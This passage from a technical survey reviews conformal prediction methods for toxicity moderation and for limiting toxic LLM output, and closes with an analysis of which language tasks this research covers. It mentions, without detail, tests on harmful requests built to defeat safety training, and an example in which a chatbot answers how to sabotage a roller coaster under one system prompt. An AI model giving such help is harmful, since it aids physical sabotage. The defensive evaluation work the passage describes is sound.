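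When Lai and colleagues built the ghost annotator from the other three datasets, the share was always lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, at 21–22%, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at 28–29%. They attribute this to a bias in the text that all the models were trained on. But the groups have only 169 and 133 members, so the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, and both results are about one standard error from 25%. The agreement between models is little extra evidence, because every comparison uses the same annotators. When the ghost annotator was built from Disentangling itself, the share for the young men from sub-Saharan Africa ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model.

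The misfit scores are again Brier scores. Lai and colleagues use a calibration set to put the scores on a common scale, but they don't compute a cut-off for a coverage target. The method describes how models differ from annotators and gives no guarantee about new comments.

### Contested comments and costly mistakes

Villate-Castillo and colleagues send comments to moderators when the label is in doubt or when annotators disagree. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, shows that detecting these two problems can require different signals. Yadav tested a commercial model on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, the source of the Jigsaw comments, with extra weight on contested ones. The model returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment.

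For each comment, the model answered ten yes-or-no questions. One asked whether the comment was toxic, and six asked about specific types such as threats and insults. Yadav compared two signals for choosing which comments a person should read. The first is how close the main toxicity probability is to 0.5. The second, called decomposition-spread, is the average entropy of the probabilities for the six types, which is high when several are close to 0.5.

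The first test was to find the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most. Yadav measured success by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a contested comment above an uncontested one. Guessing scores 0.5. The main probability scored 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, and the spread scored 0.750. The model was often very confident about sarcastic comments that divided the annotators.

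The second test was to reduce the cost of mistakes. Leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and asking a moderator costs 0.5. Yadav treats the share of annotators who found a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic, which gives these expected costs:

| Share who found it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Ask a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
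| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Asking a moderator about an evenly split comment has no benefit, because removing the comment without review gives the same loss. Moderators are most useful for comments that about one in six annotators find toxic. On a measure that summarizes loss over all possible numbers of reviews (lower is better), choosing comments by the main probability scored 0.504. Choosing them by the spread scored 0.542, hardly better than choosing at random (0.546).

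The main probability did well partly by coincidence. The model overestimates toxicity: when it gives a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of annotators call the comment toxic, which happens to be near the most useful range. After recalibration, choosing the comments closest to 50% was worse than choosing at random, while choosing those closest to the 17% threshold again scored 0.504. The ranking also depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. The main probability ranked first in 12 of 15 weightings, but the spread ranked first when leaving up a toxic comment counted only twice as much as a wrongful removal.

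The spread is also only slightly better at finding contested comments. On 435 comments that several models scored, it raised the commercial model's AUROC only from 0.562 to 0.607. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, had a higher AUROC with its main probability (0.748) than with the spread (0.681). On hate-speech data from another source, the spread's AUROC was only 0.52, perhaps because questions about types of toxicity don't match what people disagree about in that data.

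Yadav gives no coverage guarantee and treats conformal prediction as a separate matter, because it sets the threshold for review but does not determine which signal to use. The signal still affects the prediction sets, because the toxicity probability determines which comments get both labels. If that probability is unrelated to disagreement, as it was for the commercial model, the comments with both labels will not be the contested ones. Calibrating on individual annotators' labels would still reach 90% coverage on average, but many comments on which people agree would have to get both labels.

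## Limiting toxicity in text that models generate

Unlike a website moderator, who judges comments written by other people, a company that runs a chatbot has to limit toxic text from its own model. It can change the model's instructions, generate another reply or decline to answer. A new reply has no human label, so a classifier such as Detoxify scores it, and the score serves as the loss. A guarantee that 95% of replies stay below a toxicity of 0.05 is then a guarantee about Detoxify's scores, so a politely worded insult that scores 0.02 counts as harmless.

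### Measuring the worst outputs

Most replies are harmless, so the average toxicity reveals little about the worst ones. Suppose ten replies have these scores:

0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.90

Consider ten replies whose toxicity scores average 0.15, with the two worst scoring 0.40 and 0.90. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest score such that at least a fraction β of the replies score at or below it. For β = 0.8, it is the eighth-lowest score, 0.10. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst 1 − β of the scores, which is (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65. If the worst reply scored 0.50 instead of 0.90, VaR would still be 0.10, but CVaR would fall to 0.45. Limiting VaR therefore restricts how many replies are bad, and limiting CVaR also restricts how bad they are.

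Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test bound averages over examples. VaR and CVaR depend on the ranking of the scores, so they need different bounds.

### Choosing a system prompt

Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use calibration to choose among several candidates:

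1. Run the LLM with each system prompt on the same sample of user queries, and score every reply for toxicity.
2. For each system prompt, compute an upper confidence bound on VaR, CVaR or another measure of risk.
3. Keep those whose bound is below the limit, and use the most helpful of them.

With 3,500 replies and β = 0.925, the 3,238th smallest score estimates the VaR, but the true value may be higher. The 3,264th smallest score is at least as high as the true VaR with 95% probability, based on a binomial calculation. Keeping that probability for 20 system prompts at once requires roughly the 3,282nd. The bound that Zollo and colleagues use covers all levels of β together, so it is somewhat more conservative.

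They tested the method with 20 system prompts on Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11.3 billion parameters. They required that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of at most 0.05 on Detoxify. Another model rated helpfulness. On new queries, the system prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke the limit, while the most helpful prompt that had passed the test stayed within it. The two prompts differ only slightly in wording, as the first calls for a chatbot that is accurate, wise and friendly, and the second for one that is positive, knowledgeable and kind. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot answered under the first prompt and refused under the second.

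The limit does not cover the other 7.5% of replies, which is 75,000 a day for a chatbot that writes a million. It is also an average over users, so someone who regularly asks about sensitive subjects may get toxic replies much more often. Sometimes no system prompt passes, in which case Zollo and colleagues suggest improving the model.

They also tested a correction for hostile users. They had 40,000 scored replies to ordinary queries, and 38,961 queries written to provoke harmful replies, which they treated as unscored. Their program estimated how typical each ordinary query was of the hostile ones and was more likely to keep the more typical ones. Without this correction, the bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the true value of 0.00083. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which is valid but almost 19 times the true value. The median also doesn't measure how toxic the worst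 replies are. The correction is more useful when people have to score the replies, because a developer who uses a classifier could run the chatbot on the hostile queries and score the results directly.

### Setting a cut-off with human ratings

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings for calibration. A machine still scores every new response, but the human ratings determine how low the response's score has to be.

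1. For each calibration prompt, the LLM writes several responses. A machine scores each one for toxicity, and people rate it.
2. For each possible cut-off λ, the program keeps the responses with a machine score below λ and records the worst human rating among them. If none are left, the LLM declines to answer, which counts as a rating of 0.
3. The program computes the CVaR of these worst ratings over all the prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
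4. It chooses the highest λ at which the result is within the limit α, provided that every lower λ also passes.

Suppose there are ten calibration prompts, β is 0.8 and α is 0.30. CVaR is then the average of the two highest recorded ratings:

| Cut-off for the machine score | Two highest human ratings | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.90 | 0.65 |

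Without the margin, the cut-off is 0.4. If the third-highest rating in the middle row is 0.10, the margin for 95% confidence is about 0.2 with ten prompts, and 0.4 does not pass. With 1,000 prompts and the same spread of ratings, the margin is about 0.02, and 0.4 passes.

Using the worst rating ensures that the risk never falls as λ rises. It also lets the program pick any response that passes the cut-off, such as the most informative one.

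The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, but machine scores need not match human judgments. A poor match only makes the cut-off stricter. For the main version of the method, the probability of staying within the limit approaches at least 1 − δ as the number of calibration prompts grows, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Two other versions have guarantees for any number of prompts but are more cautious. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simpler one treats the top 1.75% of ratings as the worst possible. At β = 0.9 this is 17.5% of the tail, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the bound can't fall below 0.175, even if every response is harmless.

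Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that models may continue in a toxic way. LLaMA-2-7B wrote 40 responses to each prompt, and a filter removed poor and repetitive ones. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35 and β from 0.5 to 0.9. All three versions kept CVaR within the limit, and the main version came closest to it.

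The experiment used scores from the original Detoxify model in place of human ratings, and the machine scores came from a copy of Detoxify retrained on a biased selection of comments. It therefore shows that the calibration works when two scores disagree, but not how well it works with real human ratings. The two models probably also miss some of the same toxic text. If both give a disguised insult a low score, the experiment treats it as harmless.

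A strict cut-off requires extra sampling because, in use, the LLM writes responses until one passes. The expected number of responses for a given prompt is one divided by the probability of passing. If 90% of responses pass for half the prompts and 10% for the other half, the average is (1.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.6 responses per prompt, even though the average pass rate is 50%. The main version needed the fewest samples. The number of samples also fell as the rank correlation between the two scores rose from 0.57 to 0.78, so a better classifier reduces computation.

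The theorem does not fully cover sampling without a limit. Calibration counts a prompt as safe if none of its stored responses pass, because the LLM is then supposed to decline. If the program keeps sampling for such a prompt, it may eventually accept a response whose risk was never measured in calibration. Declining after a fixed number of attempts, as in calibration, avoids this.

### When users change their behaviour

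A chatbot's users may change over time or try to provoke it. In a follow-up, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the cut-off after every reply. The program computes

ℓ = c + max(r − c, 0)/(1 − β)

where r is the toxicity of the reply and c is a running estimate of VaR. The average of ℓ equals CVaR when c has its best value. For the ten scores at the start, with c = 0.10, it is 0.10 + 5 × (0.30 + 0.80)/10 = 0.65, as before.

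The program lowers the cut-off when ℓ is above the limit and raises it when ℓ is below. With a limit of 0.30, a reply with a toxicity of 0.05 gives ℓ = 0.10, and the cut-off rises slightly. A reply with a toxicity of 0.90 gives ℓ = 4.10, and the cut-off falls by 19 times as much.

The theorem holds even if users choose their queries to defeat the system. After T replies, CVaR exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by √T, but the constant is large. At β = 0.9, the formulas give a maximum excess of about 0.3 after 10,000 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.03 after a million. This is a worst case, and the excess should be smaller in ordinary use. The program also needs a toxicity score for each reply after sending it, so either people rate every reply or a classifier's score is again the loss.

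### Switching to a more cautious model

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a "Primary" model meant to be helpful with a more cautious "Guardian", which can be a model or a person. The Primary scores each available reply for helpfulness. If the top-scoring reply leads every other by more than a threshold λ, the program uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the replies within λ of the top score. For example, with λ = 0.62 and scores of 0.90 and 0.40, the lead is only 0.50, so the Guardian chooses.

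The loss is the difference between the Guardian's score for the best reply overall and its score for the best reply within λ of the favourite. Raising λ never increases this loss, so conformal risk control finds the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss within a limit, provided the examples are exchangeable.

The safety test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with two replies each. Annotators had marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and had rated the severity of any safety violation from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the Primary. They calibrated on 500 pairs, tested on another 500 and averaged over 30 random splits. Excess severity is measured relative to the less severe reply:

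| Limit on excess severity | Measured excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Guardian used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian only | 0.000 | 15.6% | 100% |

The method met every limit. At a limit of 0.30, it also chose the more helpful reply 3.7 percentage points more often than a random mix of the two decision-makers with the same risk. But GPT-4.1 alone agreed with the annotators about helpfulness only 51.9% of the time, barely above chance, so these pairs are a poor test of how much helpfulness the method preserves.

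The Guardian was a rule rather than a model. It always chose the reply with the lower severity rating in the dataset, and new replies have no such ratings. A person in its place would have to judge 72% of the pairs at a limit of 0.30. A classifier could do this faster, but the guarantee would then apply to the classifier's scores. Even the human labels conflict. In this selection of pairs, the less severe reply should never have been the more helpful one, but it was in 15.6% of them. In those pairs, the reply that annotators called safer apparently had the higher severity rating.

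The method can also save money. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 alone answered 83.3% correctly. Letting the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano answer when it was confident, with a permitted loss of 10 percentage points, gave 76.6% accuracy at about two thirds of the cost. Both tests are multiple-choice, and Overman and Bayati note that free text would require other loss functions.

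### Checking each claim as the model writes

Generating whole responses and discarding the bad ones wastes computation if the problem is in one sentence. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks the text while the LLM is writing it. At the end of each claim, usually a sentence, a guardrail model (a classifier for unsafe content) estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. If that probability does not exceed the probability of every unsafe category by a chosen margin, the program deletes the last claim and the LLM writes it again. If the LLM gets stuck, the program randomly changes the LLM's internal state to produce more varied text.

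Calibration follows Learn-then-Test. The risk of an output is one minus the probability of "safe" that the guardrail assigns to it. If 100 calibration outputs have an average risk of 0.04, the upper bound on the average risk at 90% confidence is about 0.09. One theorem is worded as if the bound applied to each output, but its proof covers only the average.

Contrary to another theorem, checking claim by claim doesn't always produce the same distribution of texts as writing complete responses and discarding the unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that a text with an unsafe beginning can't become safe later, which is false for a text that quotes an insult to condemn it. The theorem can fail even when this assumption holds. Suppose the LLM is equally likely to begin with safe claim A or safe claim B. Every continuation of A is safe, but only one in ten continuations of B is. Discarding complete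 responses leaves ten texts that begin with A for every one that begins with B, whereas rewriting only the last claim leaves equal numbers of both. The limit on risk doesn't depend on this theorem, because calibration measures the outputs that the program actually produces.

Kang and colleagues tested the method with two Llama models on harmful requests that included text designed to defeat the models' safety training. The risk stayed below the limit of 0.10 in every setting they tested. Generating a response took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the program stored earlier computations. Generating ten responses and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher average risk.

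The measured risk is low partly because the program rewrites claims until the guardrail no longer flags them, and the same guardrail then scores the result. Suppose 20% of drafts are harmful, and the guardrail flags 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. Then 2.6% of the drafts that pass are harmful, although the guardrail flagged none of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier and may fail when new kinds of attack appear.

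### What carries over to detection

A guarantee about a classifier's scores doesn't correct the classifier's errors. If the classifier flags 70% of toxic replies and no harmless ones, a limit of 7.5% on flagged replies allows up to 10.7% of all replies to be toxic. Calculating the risk more exactly doesn't correct these errors either. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier that does not use conformal prediction, calculates bounds on the risk of toxic responses, but it counts a response as toxic if the classifier Detoxify gives any prefix of it a score of at least 0.5.

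The method with human ratings is the most useful for moderating comments, because it could limit toxicity as people judge it. In the Jigsaw data, the rating could be the share of annotators who called a comment toxic. A website could choose its classifier's cut-off so that this share, counted as 0 for removed comments, averages no more than a chosen limit among the worst 10% of comments. An insult that all the annotators call toxic would count for more than a sarcastic remark that divides them.

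Collecting ratings would also be cheaper for website comments than for a chatbot's responses. With up to 32 responses to each of 6,000 calibration prompts, people might have to rate 192,000 texts for a chatbot, compared with 6,000 comments for a website. But a website can't generate a new comment when one fails the cut-off, so a poor classifier leads to wrongful removals or more work for moderators instead of more computation.

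## How research effort is spread over tasks

Two surveys make it possible to estimate how much conformal prediction research each language task has received. Campos and colleagues' 2024 survey covers natural language processing in general, while Ashby and colleagues' survey covers only LLMs, up to March 2026. Together they describe about 130 studies, nine of which appear in both.

### How the surveys chose their studies

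Campos and colleagues surveyed only conformal methods for language tasks. They don't explain how they searched for papers or which ones they rejected. Their chapter on applications describes 32 studies: 14 on classification, tagging and related tasks, 11 on generating text, 3 on evaluation and 4 on saving computation.

Ashby and colleagues paired four phrases for the method, such as "conformal prediction" and "conformal risk control", with four for the models, such as "large language models" and "small language models". They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for all 16 pairs, and used Google Scholar to look for preprints and dissertations. They found 488 papers. Removing duplicates and checking titles and abstracts left 165, and reading those in full left 106.

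Ashby and colleagues included only papers in English that used at least one model that generates text, which excluded studies that used only BERT-type models. They also rejected papers below an internal quality threshold that they don't describe, so nobody else could reproduce the selection exactly.

These rules strongly affect the count for classification and tagging, where most early studies used BERT-type models. The search phrases would also miss many of these studies, because their abstracts may not mention language models.

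### The most popular tasks

Ashby and colleagues identified 53 tasks and 197 datasets in the 106 studies. The table shows the five most common tasks. The last column counts the entries in the review's list of studies.

| Task | Share reported in the review | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Open question answering (no options offered) | 15% | 41 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 11% | 29 |
| Reasoning | 11% | 29 |
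| Mathematics | 6% | 17 |
| Reading comprehension | 6% | 15 |

The percentages appear to be shares of all task mentions. Because many studies mention several tasks, these shares understate how common question answering is. About two in five studies include open questions, and more than a quarter include multiple-choice questions. About half of the 53 tasks appear in only one study.

Dataset use is similarly concentrated. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers, appears in 23 studies and MMLU in 20, and more than a third of all studies use at least one of the two. Many of the other 195 datasets appear only once or twice. Ashok and May used 32 of the 197 datasets in one paper, which raises the total considerably.

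Ashby and colleagues observe that researchers tend either to use the few standard benchmarks in their field or to bring their own data, as is common in robotics. Standard benchmarks make methods easier to compare, but researchers may end up tuning their methods to them. New datasets avoid this problem, but then a smaller prediction set may only mean the questions were easier.

Testing on a single dataset is a weakness even in popular areas. Ashby and colleagues name seven studies that did this, three using only MMLU and one using only TriviaQA. Ashby and colleagues recommend using at least four datasets that test different abilities. For example, a study that uses three sets of exam questions could replace two of them with tests of reading comprehension and logic.

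### Classification, tagging and toxicity

The next table shows how many studies each survey includes on less popular tasks. A study can appear in more than one row, and *Prompt Risk Control*, one of the studies on limiting toxicity, appears in both columns.

| Task | LLM review, 2026 (106 studies) | General survey, 2024 (32 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| General text classification | 3 | 7 |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 4 |
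| Paraphrase detection | 0 | 2 |
| Extracting entities, events or relations | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0 | 1 |
| Syntactic parsing | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | 0 |
| Limiting toxicity in generated text | 2 | 1 |

Excluding its last row, the table contains seven different studies from the LLM review (7% of that review's total) and 15 from the general survey (47%). The LLM review has an eighth classification study, but it classifies patients by skin disease and legislators by ideology, not texts. Conformal researchers worked on text classification earlier and with other models, so anyone who read only the newer review would conclude that they had hardly touched it.

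Only one LLM study, by Ashok and May, names toxicity detection as a task. Toxicity was one of five kinds of classification they tested. Their probes predict the label the LLM itself assigns, so no study in the review measures how often prediction sets include the human label of a comment.

The studies on limiting toxicity are harder to find because Ashby and colleagues list them under "LLM-alignment". The two in the table are *Prompt Risk Control*, which chooses a chatbot's system prompt, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, which uses human ratings to set a cut-off. *Conformal Arbitrage* would be a third if limits on the severity of safety violations were counted.

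Three pieces of work on toxicity detection are missing from both columns: the example in the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, the moderation system of Villate-Castillo and colleagues, and Örnbratt's work on separate types of toxicity. All three use BERT-type models, so the LLM review would have excluded them. Together with the probes of Ashok and May, they narrow the gap that Villate-Castillo and colleagues pointed out in 2024, but four is still few compared with 41 studies of open question answering.

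Some studies of entity recognition are also missing from both surveys, including Singer and colleagues' work on whole label sequences and Rombach and Mehdiyev's tests on shop receipts.

### Tasks with one study or none

Neither survey lists any work on syntactic parsing, which determines the grammatical structure of a sentence, or on coreference resolution, which determines, for example, who a pronoun refers to. Such work may still exist, because the LLM review would have missed a parsing study that used an older type of model, and the general survey ends in 2024.

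Parsing poses no obvious technical obstacle to conformal prediction. Many parsers can list the most probable structures for a sentence, so a developer could calibrate a cut-off for them as Singer and colleagues did for label sequences.

Other tasks have only one study each in the two surveys. Dey and colleagues studied part-of-speech tagging on a single collection of texts, the Brown Corpus. Campos and colleagues mention one study of speech recognition, in which Ernez and colleagues used conformal risk control to limit the share of wrong words. The LLM review lists one study, with one dataset, on translating questions into database queries. Proving theorems in a formal language also has one study, which used two datasets.

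Another example is relation classification, the task of deciding how two things mentioned in a text are connected, such as whether a person founded a company or works for it. Fisch and colleagues studied new relations with only a few labelled examples each, far too few for ordinary calibration. They used related tasks with more data to learn both a nonconformity score and a way to predict the cut-off. According to Campos and colleagues, the prediction sets averaged fewer than two labels at a 95% coverage target. This approach could help with rare types of toxicity, such as threats, but neither survey mentions a test of this.

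Testing on a single dataset can show that a method works, but it shows little about how large the prediction sets will be on other text. For example, Singer and colleagues' sets of label sequences were much larger on old news articles than on Wikipedia sentences. The same could be true of part-of-speech tagging. The Brown Corpus consists of carefully edited prose, and the sets might be much larger on social media posts.

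### Languages other than English

Ashby and colleagues required papers to be in English but did not restrict the language of the data, and they give no count by language. The studies they list include a few tests in languages other than English. Ulmer and colleagues translated from German and Japanese, CP-Router was tested on chemistry questions in Chinese, and RACER, which picks a small group of LLMs for each question, was tested on a Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

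Studies outside the LLM review add Czech documents, several language pairs in work on translation quality, and nine languages tested by Singer and colleagues. Singer and colleagues found that coverage differed between languages, so results for English may not hold for others. The tutorial's example is the only work on toxicity detection that includes several languages.

### Closed models

The 106 studies tested 224 different models, many of them in several studies, for a total of 424 tests. Meta's Llama models made up 32% of these tests, Alibaba's Qwen models 17% and OpenAI's GPT models 15%, while no study tested a model from Anthropic. Ashby and colleagues classify 81% of the models as open, meaning that anyone can download them.

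Open models are cheaper to test and provide the probabilities that many nonconformity scores need. They also stay the same, whereas a company can change a closed model after a developer has calibrated it. But many people use closed models, so Ashby and colleagues recommend that 40% of the models tested be closed. They add that researchers used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, to test many of the methods that need only sampled text.

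Some newer work includes closed models. The online *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs* describes the medical study *Knowing When to Abstain*, which tested both open and closed models. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* tested GPT-6 Luna alongside an open model. Such studies matter because set sizes measured on small open models are probably larger than they would be for today's best models.

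### Tests under changed data

Most studies draw their calibration and test examples from the same source, but the LLM review includes at least four that deliberately change the data between calibration and testing. One of these, a study of MMLU subjects by Lin and colleagues, weights calibration questions by their similarity to the test questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *SConU* (2025), instead filter out unusual questions. Their method compares the model's uncertainty about a new question with its uncertainty about the calibration questions. If the resulting p-value is too small, the method treats the question as an outlier and builds no prediction set. The method can be very cautious. In the comparison by Ashby and colleagues, its coverage on MMLU was about 9.5 percentage points above the 90% target.

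A third study, CoFact, deals with users whose questions change over time. It keeps estimating how the mix of questions has changed and reweights the calibration data accordingly, without needing labels for the new answers. Its authors simulated gradual, periodic and random changes. Ashby and colleagues report these results for medical questions, with a target of 90% of answers free of false claims:

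| Method | Answers free of false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter for false claims | 81–83% | about 91% |
| CoFact | about 90% | about 72% |

CoFact kept only about 15% of the claims in a test built from chatbot conversations. Its guarantee covers the average error over time, so its error rate can be high for a while after the mix of questions changes. It also assumes that only this mix changes, and that similar claims remain equally likely to be true.

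The fourth study combines weighting with rejection and was also tested on question answering. None of the four deals with toxicity, although moderators have a strong reason to expect the data to change, because users disguise insults.

### Why attention is uneven

Neither survey investigates why researchers chose their tasks, so any explanation has to come from the pattern itself.

Concern about false statements by LLMs explains much of how research effort is spread over tasks. Ashby and colleagues sort the methods into six groups and describe three of them (checking claims, declining to answer and looking up documents) as ways to reduce false statements. Campos and colleagues also present such statements as a reason to apply conformal prediction to LLMs. The LLM review found no relevant work from before 2023, which fits this explanation because ChatGPT had made the problem widely known shortly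 before then. The same concern draws attention away from classification, because a program that picks one of two labels can't produce made-up facts.

Tasks with clear right answers are also easier to study, because calibration requires deciding whether each answer is correct. A program can check a letter or a number instantly. Even in open question answering, the most popular dataset has short reference answers that are fairly easy to match. Toxicity is harder to judge because annotators disagree. But ease of checking can't fully explain which tasks get studied, since part-of-speech tags are also easy to check and almost no studies cover them.

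Researchers return to TriviaQA and MMLU because these benchmarks are ready to use, but availability doesn't explain why they have neglected toxicity detection, for which the large Jigsaw dataset exists. Conformal prediction researchers probably take up a benchmark mainly after others in the field have published results on it. A new method for MMLU can be compared with a dozen earlier ones, while someone who starts with toxic comments has to build the baselines too. This would lead researchers to keep working on the tasks that were chosen early.

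Some tasks also leave little room for a method to produce smaller prediction sets. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, BERT's sets seldom contain more than one tag at ordinary coverage targets. A researcher who wants to show smaller sets will learn more from multiple-choice exam questions for which a model's sets still contain several answers. This may explain the lack of work on tagging, but it doesn't apply to toxicity detection, where catching most toxic comments still means many false alarms.

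The shortage of toxicity studies may also reflect chance or a small amount of research on toxicity detection in general. The surveys don't compare their counts with the total amount of research on each task. If 1% of all LLM papers dealt with toxicity detection, a review of 106 papers would be expected to include about one, as this review does. Even if the share were 3%, a random selection of 106 papers would include at most one about 17% of the time. The count therefore shows that there is little evidence about toxicity detection, but not that conformal researchers avoid the subject more than others do.

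Concern about false statements and the move from BERT to LLMs seem to explain most of the overall pattern. For toxicity, the most plausible additional reasons are disagreement among annotators and the lack of earlier results to compare with. Disagreement is a weaker reason to avoid the task now that Stutz and colleagues have shown how to calibrate on individual annotators' labels.
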